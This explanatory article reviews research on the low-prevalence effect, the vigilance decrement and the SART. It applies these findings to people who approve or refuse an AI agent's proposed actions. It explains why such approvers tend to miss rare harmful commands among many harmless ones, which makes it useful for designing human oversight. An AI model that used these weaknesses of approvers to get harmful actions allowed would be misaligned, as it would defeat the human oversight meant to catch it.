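# Why people miss rare errors: the low-prevalence effect, the vigilance decrement, and human approval of AI agents' actions

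## How misses of rare events are measured

People miss a target more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They also describe a vigilance decrement, a fall in detection the longer a person keeps watching. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks and from work such as baggage screening and reading mammograms, where targets are rare and a miss can be fatal.

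Similar conditions arise when a person supervises an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. In one arrangement, the agent asks permission before each action, and a person, the approver, allows or refuses it. Nearly all of the proposed actions are harmless, and the question is how often the approver will fail to catch one that is not.

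### Hits, misses and false alarms

A target is the thing a person is trying to detect, such as a weapon in a bag, a tumour on a mammogram, or a harmful command among an agent's proposals. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, prevalence is 1%.

An approver who refuses a harmful proposal scores a hit, and one who allows it commits a miss. Refusing a harmless proposal is a false alarm. Allowing one is called a correct rejection because the approver correctly rejects the idea that a target, here a harmful proposal, is present. The hit rate is the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses, and the miss rate is the share the approver allows. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that the approver refuses.

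The percentage of correct answers is close to useless as a score when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, an approver who allows everything is right 99% of the time but has a hit rate of zero. The hit rate alone is no better, since an approver who refuses everything catches every harmful proposal but also stops the agent from doing any work. Measuring performance therefore requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless proposals the approver refuses.

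### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, turns those two rates into separate measures of how well a person can tell targets from harmless cases and how willing the person is to report a target.

Suppose each proposal gives the approver some impression of danger. Harmful proposals give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from harmful and harmless proposals overlap. A command that wipes a database may look routine, and one that only clears a temporary folder may look alarming. The approver refuses a proposal when the impression exceeds a certain level, called the criterion.

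The standard model represents the impressions as two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for targets. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the person cannot tell the cases apart at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the midpoint between the peaks. A person with c = 0 leans neither way. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence and reports fewer targets. Nobody can observe the impressions themselves, but the two rates are enough to recover both quantities:

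d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows why sensitivity should be separated from the criterion, using two imaginary people who take a memory test on 25 old faces and 25 new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly accepts half of the new. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, so the first appears to have the better memory. But both have a d′ of about 2, and they differ only in their criterion, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second.

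Published values of c do not all follow the same sign convention. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula, so that a negative value means reluctance to report. Wixted's printed formula also omits it, although his prose follows the usual convention, in which a positive value means reluctance.

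The model assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as the more doubtful assumption. If the widths differ, a change in the criterion alone will change the computed d′, so a person who has only become more cautious will seem to have become better or worse at the task. Testing this assumption requires graded answers ("probably harmful", "certainly harmful"), because yes-or-no answers cannot reveal the problem.

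### The criterion that pays best

There is no single correct criterion. The best one depends on how common targets are and on what each kind of error costs.

Write p for prevalence. For any given impression, a person who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should report a target when

p × (likelihood of this impression from a target) × (cost of a miss)

is larger than

(1 − p) × (likelihood of this impression from a harmless case) × (cost of a false alarm).

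Dividing through gives a threshold, β, for the ratio of the two likelihoods. For two normal curves of equal width the logarithm of that ratio at any point equals d′ times the distance from the midpoint, so the best criterion follows at once:

ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

c = ln β / d′

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the same rule in terms of payoffs, defining the cost of an error as the payoff for the right answer minus the payoff for the wrong one.

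Take a person with d′ = 2, which is fairly good discrimination. The table applies the rule to 10,000 cases.

| Situation | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Targets missed | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 50%, errors cost the same | 0 | 84% | 16% | 793 of 5,000 | 793 | 84.1% |
| Prevalence 1%, errors cost the same | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 90 of 100 | 5 | 99.05% |
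| Prevalence 1%, a miss costs 99 times as much | 0 | 84% | 16% | 16 of 100 | 1,571 | 84.1% |
| Prevalence 1%, person never reports a target | none | 0% | 0% | 100 of 100 | 0 | 99.00% |

At 1% prevalence and equal costs, ln β is ln 99, or about 4.6, and dividing it by a d′ of 2 puts the optimal criterion at 2.3. A person who uses that criterion misses nine targets in ten but gives as many correct answers as possible, with 95 errors in 10,000 cases. With a criterion of 0, the same person would make 1,587 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. Answering "no target" every time without looking would produce 100 errors, only five more than the optimal criterion. A high miss rate alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone was careless or tired.

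Few people would treat a missed weapon, tumour or destructive command as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, that ratio cancels the 99-to-1 odds against a target, and the best criterion returns to 0. The person then catches 84 of the 100 targets but raises 1,571 false alarms, refusing about 19 harmless cases for every harmful one caught. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the errors total about 3,100 units, against about 8,900 for someone who stays at 2.3. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion drops to about −1.2, where the person catches 98% of targets and refuses 56% of everything harmless. An approver who refused that much would probably be told to stop, or the approval step would be switched off. This is one reason why the weights people give to misses and false alarms can differ from those their organisation says it uses.

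People tend to move only part of the way towards the ideal criterion given by the rule. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which listeners earned four times as much for correctly naming a high tone as a low one. With a d′ of about 3.5, the best criterion was −0.4, leaning towards "high". Healthy listeners averaged −0.13, and listeners with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05. The shift in that experiment came from unequal rewards, but if people also adjust only partly to rarity, someone with d′ = 2 at 1% prevalence would settle on a criterion between 0 and 2.3 and catch more than 10% of targets. The formula also doesn't account for how the impression of danger is formed. A person who expects to find nothing may look for less time and so gather less evidence.

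### Rarity and time on task

Experimenters measure the low-prevalence effect by showing people the same kinds of case under two conditions, one with many targets and one with few, and comparing the miss rates. The standard modern demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for tools among other objects.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a prevalence between 1% and 30% with one near 50%. The criterion was much higher when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations of people's scores (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. So when targets were rare, people in these experiments could tell them from harmless items about as well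 as when they were common, but were less willing to report one, as expected from the rule for the best criterion.

The size of that number is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the studies explain much of the pattern, and they doubt that unpublished results would overturn the finding. They had the necessary data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. None of the pooled comparisons covers a prevalence below 1%, although targets are rarer than that in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

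The vigilance decrement is measured by comparing detection early and late in the same session, with prevalence held constant. The measure goes back to Norman Mackworth's clock-watching experiment, in which observers detected fewer irregular movements of a clock hand as time passed. Targets in watch-keeping tasks are usually rare, so an observer may already miss many of them in the first few minutes, and the decrement includes only the further decline.

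A falling hit rate can come from lower sensitivity or a higher criterion, and the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two. Suppose an observer starts a watch with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0, which gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and an hour later the hit rate is 69%. The false-alarm rate will now be 7% if only the criterion has changed, rising to 0.5, or 31% if only sensitivity has changed, falling to 1.

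Whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed determines which remedy is worth trying. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when factory inspectors find fewer faulty items late in a shift, the usual cause is a change in criterion, and that remedies aimed at the criterion would fail if sensitivity were to blame. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticize researchers for persistently equating the decrement with a loss of sensitivity, often on the basis of hit rates alone, which cannot support the claim. They also note that people make almost no false alarms in classic vigilance tasks, so the rate can hardly fall further, and a stricter criterion looks just like poorer sensitivity. The same problem arises in the worked example, where a person with d′ = 2 and c = 2.3 who sees 990 harmless cases will make, on average, half a false alarm.

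As a solution, Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a task in which pictures appear one after another, most for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120, and people respond only to the longer ones. Detection starts to decline within three minutes, so an experimenter can repeat the test many times in one sitting. False alarms are rare in this task too. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest raising them by changing the instructions, the rewards or the prevalence, but they had not tested this when they wrote.

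An experimenter can study rarity and time together by showing many targets to some people and few to others, then comparing the start of the session with the end in each group. If only rarity matters, the group with few targets misses a larger share of them from the outset and the gap stays constant. If only time matters, the two groups decline together. But people also need time to learn how rare the targets are. Someone who practises on a set where half the cases contain a target, and then begins a session where 1% do, may gradually raise the criterion for reporting a target as empty cases pile up. That adjustment would look like a vigilance decrement even if the person were as alert as ever. Practising at the prevalence of the real session reduces the problem.

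### Why the margins of error are wide

Rare targets are hard to study because there are few of them. In 1,000 cases at 1% prevalence there are 10 targets. If a person misses 3 of them, the measured miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. At 50% prevalence the same 1,000 cases contain 500 targets, and a 30% miss rate has an interval of about 26% to 34%. To match that precision at 1% prevalence, the experimenter would need 50,000 cases. Someone who catches all 10 targets could still have a true miss rate as high as about 31%.

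Sensitivity is also hard to estimate when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common when a person sees few targets or raises few false alarms. The usual fix replaces a rate of zero with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases of that kind, so the estimate depends partly on how long the experiment lasted. A person who catches 7 of 10 targets with no false alarms gets a d′ of 3.1 if there were 100 harmless cases and 3.8 if there were 990.

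The shortage of targets is worst in studies of the vigilance decrement, which also have to divide the targets by time. Ten targets spread over six ten-minute periods average fewer than two per period, so a single miss can move a period's miss rate from 0% to 50%. Researchers get around this by testing more people and pooling their results, or by making targets more common than they would be at work.

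## The Mackworth clock and the fall in detection over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that German submarines produced. They had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, and submarines got past them. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter for the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth responded with the first systematic laboratory experiments on it.

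### The clock test

Mackworth wanted to find out how long a radar operator's shift should be, so he tested observers on a much simpler display than radar. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second. Observers had to report when it occasionally skipped a step.

Double jumps were rare. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, or 1% of the pointer's movements, while an article on Gizmodo gives about 12 in each half-hour, or 0.7%. Both would be right if each half-hour had 12 double jumps in the first 20 minutes and none in the last 10. At either rate, double jumps were about as rare as the rarest targets in the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled.

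Mackworth reported the results in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of a two-hour watch. If the fall was 10 percentage points, each observer missed about one more double jump in every twelve, though Shalev calls it drastic. Other laboratories found larger losses. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 targets an hour. One falls from about 85% detection to 75%, and the others fall from roughly 70% to slightly above 50%. In all three, observers missed a good many targets from the start.

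When Mackworth gave observers a half-hour break between two half-hour watches, their detection recovered fully. Others waited for a telephone message during a two-hour watch. Waiting lowered their detection overall, but detection rose sharply after an hour, when the message came and urged them to try harder. Mackworth also told some observers to expect more double jumps while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone", but this warning had no effect.

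The telephone call both interrupted the watch and encouraged the person keeping it, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered. Shalev describes the message as motivating. The Dalhousie reviewers treat the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, doubted that anyone had measured the decline well, and called it "more presumed than established". He collected 37 studies, published between 1950 and 1971, in which people watched for simple visual targets. When the target was stationary, such as a spot of light, detection fell only slightly and had essentially stopped falling after about 35 minutes. Moving displays produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that few researchers had checked how often people could detect the target outside the watch.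 In some studies, people did much better during the watch than on the test meant to measure their best performance. Many researchers also averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when detection changes fastest. In a later analysis, Teichner concluded that at least half of the final loss comes in the first 15 minutes.

### What makes detection fall faster

Researchers after Mackworth varied how often targets appeared and what surrounded them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* covers much of this work. People detect more targets, and detect them faster, when targets are more frequent or come at regular intervals. People who practise with frequent targets also do better in later tests than people who practise with rare ones, whether the targets in those tests are frequent or rare.

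Detection also depends on the rate of events. An event is anything the observer has to inspect, whether or not it is a target, so every movement of Mackworth's pointer counts as one. When events come faster, people detect a smaller share of the targets, and the decline over time is usually steeper. The effect remains when experimenters keep the proportion of targets constant, so the lower proportion of targets in a faster stream does not fully explain it. Mark Scerbo and colleagues found that detection also suffers when events come at irregular intervals. An observer can rest between regular events, but an irregular one may come at any moment. For an approver, the event rate is the number of proposals per hour, including the harmless ones.

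Memory also affects detection. In a simultaneous task, the observer can see everything needed for the judgement, for example when comparing two lights and reporting when one is dimmer. In a successive task, the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard, such as by reporting when both lights are dimmer than usual. Faster events, irregular timing and uncertainty about where a target will appear impair performance more in successive tasks.

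Studies conflict on how task complexity affects the decline in detection. In 1963 Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that detection declined from the first target. Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many targets throughout. Practice may explain part of the conflict. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic. Performance on the automatic task then stayed stable for the whole session, while performance on tasks that still required deliberate effort declined.

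### Criterion or sensitivity

Mackworth's hit rates alone could not show whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed. At a symposium in 1961, Donald Broadbent told other vigilance researchers that he suspected a change in the criterion. By 1963, experimenters had published contradictory answers, which *The vigilance decrement* describes in detail.

Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that observers became more cautious over a watch but no less sensitive. However, detection did not decline in that study, which left a gap in their evidence. In 1965 they tried again with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally slightly brighter. People answered "yes" or "no" to each flash and said whether they were sure. Sensitivity (d′) again did not fall.

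Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in 1963. Their observers watched a continuously moving clock hand and had to detect a brief pause. Sensitivity fell with time, even when observers knew how the targets were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where observers had to choose an answer, so a general reluctance to report could not lower their scores. The forced-choice result is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the formula for d′ to remove the effect of caution.

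A 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun supported Broadbent. Every two seconds people saw a row of six discs, and the target was a row in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. Between 2% and 36% of rows were targets, depending on the condition. People made more hits and more false alarms when targets were common, as they would with a lower criterion. Both rates tended to fall during the session. Averaged over all the prevalences, sensitivity did not change with time, but the criterion rose slightly, and it rose more when targets were rarer. Part of the decline therefore came from people growing more reluctant to report targets, especially when targets were rare and the low-prevalence effect would already have made them reluctant.

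Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies proposed in 1977 that both sides were right about different tasks. They classified published experiments by whether people watched or listened, how many sources they monitored, how fast events came, and whether the task was simultaneous or successive. Sensitivity had declined only in successive tasks with events at least every 2.5 seconds or so, and not in all of those. Parasuraman then tested the classification with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, they heard the same tone repeatedly and listened for a slightly louder one. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and the share of targets was the same at both rates. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only when the task was successive and the sounds came fast.

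In 1995 Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell in many conditions outside Parasuraman and Davies's vulnerable group. They combined 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation. The average loss was 0.73 (median 0.55), and the great majority of conditions showed some loss.

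Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on the material. See and colleagues separated judgements about physical features, such as brightness, from judgements about symbols, such as digits. When people compared a physical feature with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, 60 events a minute. When people judged symbols with all the information in view, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the other combinations, losses were slightly smaller at faster rates.

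### Sensitivity losses that may not be real

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses were artefacts, because when false alarms are already close to zero, greater caution looks like lower sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht later made the same objection to classic vigilance tasks.

This artefact can be substantial. Suppose an observer's sensitivity stays at 3 but their criterion rises from 1.5 to 2, so that their hit rate falls from 50% to 31%. If each period of the watch contains 200 harmless events, the observer will probably make no false alarms in either period. The usual correction for a false-alarm rate of zero then gives a measured d′ of 2.8 in the first period and 2.3 in the second.

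Thomson and colleagues tested their claim by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group saw these targets mixed with words for everyday objects. A second group also saw lures, which named creatures without four legs and were as common as the targets. When all responses were counted, both groups seemed to become less sensitive and more cautious. The experimenters then compared targets only with lures, which are easy to mistake for targets and so leave room for false alarms to fall. People still became more cautious, but their sensitivity did not decline.

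A group led by Nicholas Fraulini disputed Thomson and colleagues' argument in 2017 on theoretical and methodological grounds. The Dalhousie reviewers also object, in *The vigilance decrement*, that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and that a claim about "modern" vigilance tasks, which are often short and easy, should not be extended to all vigilance tasks. The artefact cannot explain Jane Mackworth and Taylor's result, for example, because most of their conditions produced plenty of false alarms and forced choice does not depend on false alarms.

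The objection holds up well elsewhere. Fernando Luna and colleagues use an attention test in which people must occasionally notice that an arrow is slightly out of its usual position. In their large comparison of laboratory and online testing, they measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′ that does not assume normal curves, and it declined only among people who had started with almost no false alarms. In 2021, Jason McCarley, Yusuke Yamani and Scott Gyles simulated observers of constant sensitivity and found that A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral in either direction. A fall in A′ over a watch may therefore come entirely from observers becoming more cautious. In the same simulations, low false-alarm rates had much less effect on a measure that adds half a case to each count before calculating sensitivity.

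### Lapses of attention

Jerison and Ronald Pickett pointed out in 1963 that an observer may also miss a target by not looking at it. Someone who looks away, dozes off or starts to daydream makes neither hits nor false alarms until attention returns. Signal detection theory has no term for these lapses, so they show up in its measures as a mixture of a higher criterion and lower sensitivity.

Presenting targets of different strengths can reveal the difference. The table shows three reasons why the hit rate on ordinary targets might fall to 67% for an observer who starts with d′ = 2 and a criterion of 0. The last column gives the hit rate on a target 2.5 times as strong, which an attentive person almost never misses.

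| What has changed | Hits on ordinary targets | False alarms | Hits on very strong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% | 100% |
| Criterion rises to 0.55 | 67% | 6% | 100% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 96% |
| Observer fails to attend to one event in five | 67% | 13% | 80% |

A researcher who used only the ordinary targets and the false alarms would estimate the inattentive observer's d′ at about 1.6 and criterion at about 0.35, even though neither has changed while the observer is attending. The very strong targets reveal the lapses because the observer misses one in five of them, which neither moderate caution nor a moderate loss of sensitivity would cause.

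A psychometric curve extends this idea to many stimulus strengths by plotting the share of "yes" answers at each one. A higher criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger stimulus before they report it. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and lapses lower its top, so that even the strongest targets do not reach 100%. McCarley and Yamani fitted such curves to early and late performance in a 2021 experiment and found strong evidence for all three changes. Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to Luna's large data set and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and lapses increased instead.

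On this evidence, the rise in the criterion is the most consistent change. Lapses also increase, at least in the few studies whose methods could detect them. Real losses of sensitivity occur in some tasks, particularly fast ones in which people must compare what they see or hear with a remembered standard. The usual size of these losses is uncertain because most of the studies behind See and colleagues' average could not rule out lapses. The Dalhousie reviewers want researchers to repeat that classification of tasks with methods that avoid the artefacts, but so far few have the data to do it. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, most researchers still rely heavily on hit rates, accuracy and reaction times.

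### Why detection falls

Researchers have attributed the decline to low arousal, changing expectations, exhausted mental resources and weakening control over attention. To explain it, Mackworth drew on the psychology of conditioning, in which an unrewarded response gradually disappears.

The **under-arousal** explanation is that a monotonous display lowers the nervous system's general level of activation. If so, sleep loss should make the decline in detection worse, and stimulants and interruptions should reduce it. Much of the evidence fits. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulated radar task in which detection fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine reversed it in rats. Caffeine also reduced it in jumping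 spiders, whose detection rate had fallen from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes.

But people on watch do not look under-aroused in every respect. When Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared a three-hour watch with a hectic task using buttons, levers and pedals, adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during both. A faster stream of events provides more stimulation, yet it makes detection worse. Jane Mackworth's version of the theory fits that result better. She proposed that the nervous system responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, and a faster stream repeats it more often.

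James Deese's expectancy theory, proposed in 1955, suggested that observers keep a running average of how often targets have appeared and use it to predict the next one. Angus Craig used the idea to explain the rising criterion, arguing that observers who expect too many targets after practice report too often at first, then report less until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that this adjustment could explain much of the decline in detection.

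Expectancy explains a change in the criterion well, as it does the lasting effect of practice with frequent targets. It explains the clock test less well. Observers can report more targets than occur only by making false alarms, so those who make almost none have no excess reports to cut. It is also not obvious why a half-hour break should restore detection if observers have merely learnt how rare double jumps are, because an expectation learnt over half an hour should last through a rest.

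**Resource depletion.** Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is hard and stressful mental work. Each judgement draws on a limited supply of mental resources, and continuous watching leaves too little time to replenish it. Detection should therefore fall faster when events come quickly, when the observer must remember a standard, or when targets are faint, and it should recover after rest. Experiments on event rate and on successive tasks broadly fit these predictions. Observers also report high workloads, above those for mental arithmetic and memory search, and in one study their reported fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch. Helton (2015) describes depletion as arguably the predominant view, opposed to the idea that monotony makes people disengage. A related idea, that monotony leads people to respond mindlessly, came from a task in which they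 must occasionally withhold a button press.

Adams's experiments are hard to reconcile with a simple version of this theory, which would predict that monitoring 36 sources for hours exhausts anyone. High ratings of effort show that watching is demanding, but not that a supply has run out.

In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a resource-control theory, in which the total supply of attention stays the same over a watch but the deliberate control needed to keep it on the task fades. In their account, the mind drifts to other thoughts by default, so weaker control would lead to more mind-wandering and more lapses. This also means that something other than rest, such as a reason to care about the task, could restore performance.

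A recent experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, bears on that prediction. People worked through 900 trials in 18 minutes, and some received periodic feedback on their performance. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and still fell by 0.40 with it, using the standard deviation of the individual changes. The feedback group also kept up its hit rate and became less cautious than the others. If depletion were the whole cause, feedback should not help so much, although a defender of that theory could answer that it persuades people to use more of their remaining resources.

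Several of these processes may act at once. Expectancy can raise the criterion in the first minutes while control over attention weakens more slowly, and a sleepy observer will have more lapses whatever else is happening. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory would explain all the findings, and the Dalhousie reviewers agree.

### From the laboratory to real watches

The tasks that measure the decline best are often the least like real work. In 1970 John Swets and Alfred Kristofferson advised researchers to use fainter targets and get false-alarm rates above 2%, so that they could estimate sensitivity reliably. Jerison resisted similar advice from Donald Norman. Jerison thought the rarity of false alarms was part of the situation Mackworth had set out to study, and that an experimenter who forced people to make more of them might be studying something else. Teichner went further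 and left measures from signal detection theory out of his analysis.

In a more realistic test, US soldiers spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, watching a lifelike scene for silhouettes of enemy troops and firing a rifle simulator when they saw one. They took longer to detect targets as time passed, and the experimenters recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. However, Teichner noted that the decline tends to affect complex displays less than simple ones, and real work usually involves more than a single pointer on a white surface.

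Rarity can matter in continuous monitoring even without a long watch. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, had people watch 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening, much as a lifeguard watches moving swimmers. A target was a disc that stayed faint for too long. People showed a low-prevalence effect when the probability of a target was 25% instead of 75%, even though 25% is far from rare. Paavola and Moore also tested a possible remedy borrowed from lifeguarding, asking some people to respond to occasional red circles as well. The extra task narrowed the gap between the 25% and 75% groups only because people missed more of the common targets, not because they found more of the rarer ones.

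Whether a target stays visible may matter most for an approver. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, and the observer could not look again. Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline over a watch when targets stay in view. A request to approve an action normally stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a brief lapse of attention may only delay the decision. Keeping the request on screen doesn't help an approver who clicks "allow" without reading it, and seeing hundreds of harmless requests can still make an approver more reluctant to refuse one.

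## The Sustained Attention to Response Task and rare "do not press" trials

In Mackworth's clock test and most later vigilance tasks, the observer responds only when a target appears. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), people press a key for nearly everything they see and must hold back when the target appears. Pressing for the target is a commission error. An approver who allows almost every proposal faces a similar demand when a harmful one arrives.

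### The task

Robertson, Manly and colleagues introduced the task in *Oops!* (1997) to measure the lapses of attention that people often report after a brain injury. A digit appears in the middle of a screen for 250 milliseconds, then a ring with a cross in it covers the same spot for 900 milliseconds, so a new digit appears every 1.15 seconds. The person presses a key for every digit except 3. The test has 225 digits, 25 of each from 1 to 9, and takes 4.3 minutes. The 3s come at irregular intervals, and the digits vary in size so that people have to read them instead of watching for one familiar shape. The instructions give speed and accuracy equal weight.

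Targets therefore make up 11% of the digits, a far higher prevalence than in the clock test. A 3 is easy to recognise, yet people still press for many of them. Robertson and colleagues compared 17 healthy people with 22 patients of similar age, sex and estimated intelligence. The healthy group pressed for 4.0 of the 25 targets on average (16%), and the patients for 7.6 (30%). Healthy people often do worse. According to Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016), in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, people normally press for 30% to 50% of targets (commission errors) but fail to press for only 5% to 10% of the other digits.

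Robertson and colleagues also gave both groups a more conventional task at the same pace, in which people pressed only when three digits in a row ran upwards or downwards. The two groups did not differ significantly on it.

### Errors as lapses of attention

People speed up before they make a commission error. In the 1997 experiment, healthy people's reaction times over the four presses before a 3 averaged 377 milliseconds when they correctly held back on the 3 and 328 milliseconds when they pressed by mistake. After an error they slowed to 363 milliseconds. Patients sped up in the same way before errors but hardly slowed afterwards.

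Robertson and colleagues explained this as a drift of attention. The digits come at a steady beat and nearly all of them need the same response, so pressing soon becomes automatic. A person whose attention has drifted keeps pressing in time with the beat and, when a 3 appears, presses out of habit before they can stop themselves. Errors did not become more common as the test went on, so Robertson and colleagues attributed them to brief lapses rather than to the gradual decline that Mackworth had measured.

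Later researchers developed two versions of this account. In the **mindlessness** version, monotony leaves people responding automatically, with little conscious thought of any kind. In the **mind-wandering** version, they are thinking about something else. Both versions involve perceptual decoupling, in which attention detaches from what the eyes are looking at, so the person does not register that the digit was a 3.

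Manly, Robertson and colleagues (1999), in *The absent mind*, tested whether the errors came from failing to maintain attention or from a general difficulty in stopping a movement. They varied how often the 3 appeared, reasoning that frequent 3s would keep reminding people of the rule, so people would need less sustained attention. In one experiment, fifteen people wrongly pressed for 33% of the 3s when 11% of digits were 3s, 26% when 22% were, and 13% when half were. Responses to the other digits became slower as 3s became more common.

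This is a low-prevalence effect, and the interval between targets mattered more than the length of the test. In the same experiment, people made errors on 38% of the 3s when they worked through 225 digits without stopping and on 33% when they could rest after every 45. That difference was not statistically significant, but 15 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the breaks.

Manly and colleagues also compared people who reported many absent-minded mistakes in everyday life with people who reported few. On the standard task, the absent-minded group averaged 8.3 errors out of 25 and the other group 4.6. When half of the digits were targets and the test came in blocks of ten, the averages were 2.0 and 1.7. Both groups still had to hold back a press in the easier version, so Manly and colleagues concluded that the ability to stop a movement did not explain the difference between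 them. They acknowledged, however, that the easier version produced too few errors to show whether the absent-minded group had gained more from the change.

The comparison used people from the two ends of the scale, which makes the link with everyday lapses look stronger than it is. Across 60 healthy people in the 1997 study, the correlation was about 0.27 with their own reports of lapses and 0.29 with reports from relatives or friends. *Measuring sustained attention after traumatic brain injury* compared 34 survivors of moderate to severe injury with 35 other people on the task. The patients' relatives and friends reported clearly more lapses in daily life, but the two groups differed little on commission errors, and errors were only weakly related to the reported lapses. Support for the association has also been limited in larger and more varied samples, according to *Probing sustained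 attention and fatigue across the lifespan*.

### Errors as haste

William Helton and others argue that the task mostly measures how people trade accuracy for speed. A person who slows down enough to check every digit loses time on the 89% of digits that need a press and gains accuracy only on the 11% that do not. Pressing quickly is a reasonable response to instructions to be both fast and accurate. Once pressing becomes a habit, people prepare the movement before the digit appears and may be unable to stop it.

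David Peebles and Daniel Bothell built a computer model of this choice in 2004. The model can "encode and click", pressing as soon as anything appears, or "encode and check", waiting to identify the digit first. A fast correct press makes it more likely to click next time, and a commission error makes it more likely to check. The model reproduces the relation between speed and errors without any lapse of attention. Manly and colleagues had considered a similar possibility in 1999, that people deliberately adjust their speed according to how well they are withholding presses.

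Speeding up before an error is therefore weak evidence for either side. The effect of rarity is weak evidence too, since both accounts predict faster responses and more errors when targets are rare. Wilson and colleagues looked for a difference in what people were thinking about. They analysed data from 28 students who each completed four versions of the task, with pictures of robots instead of digits. The proportion of pictures that required a press was 50%, 65%, 80% or 95%, and the students knew the proportion before each version began. After each version, the students filled in a questionnaire about their thoughts.

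Errors rose with the proportion of presses, slowly at first and then steeply. When 95% of the pictures required a press, students held back correctly on only about 30% of the rest. Each student almost always made more errors on the versions where they responded faster (a within-student correlation of −0.92). Students reported more thoughts about the task as the "do not press" pictures became rarer, but they should have reported fewer if mindlessness caused the errors. Their reports of unrelated thoughts were not significantly related to errors or speed.

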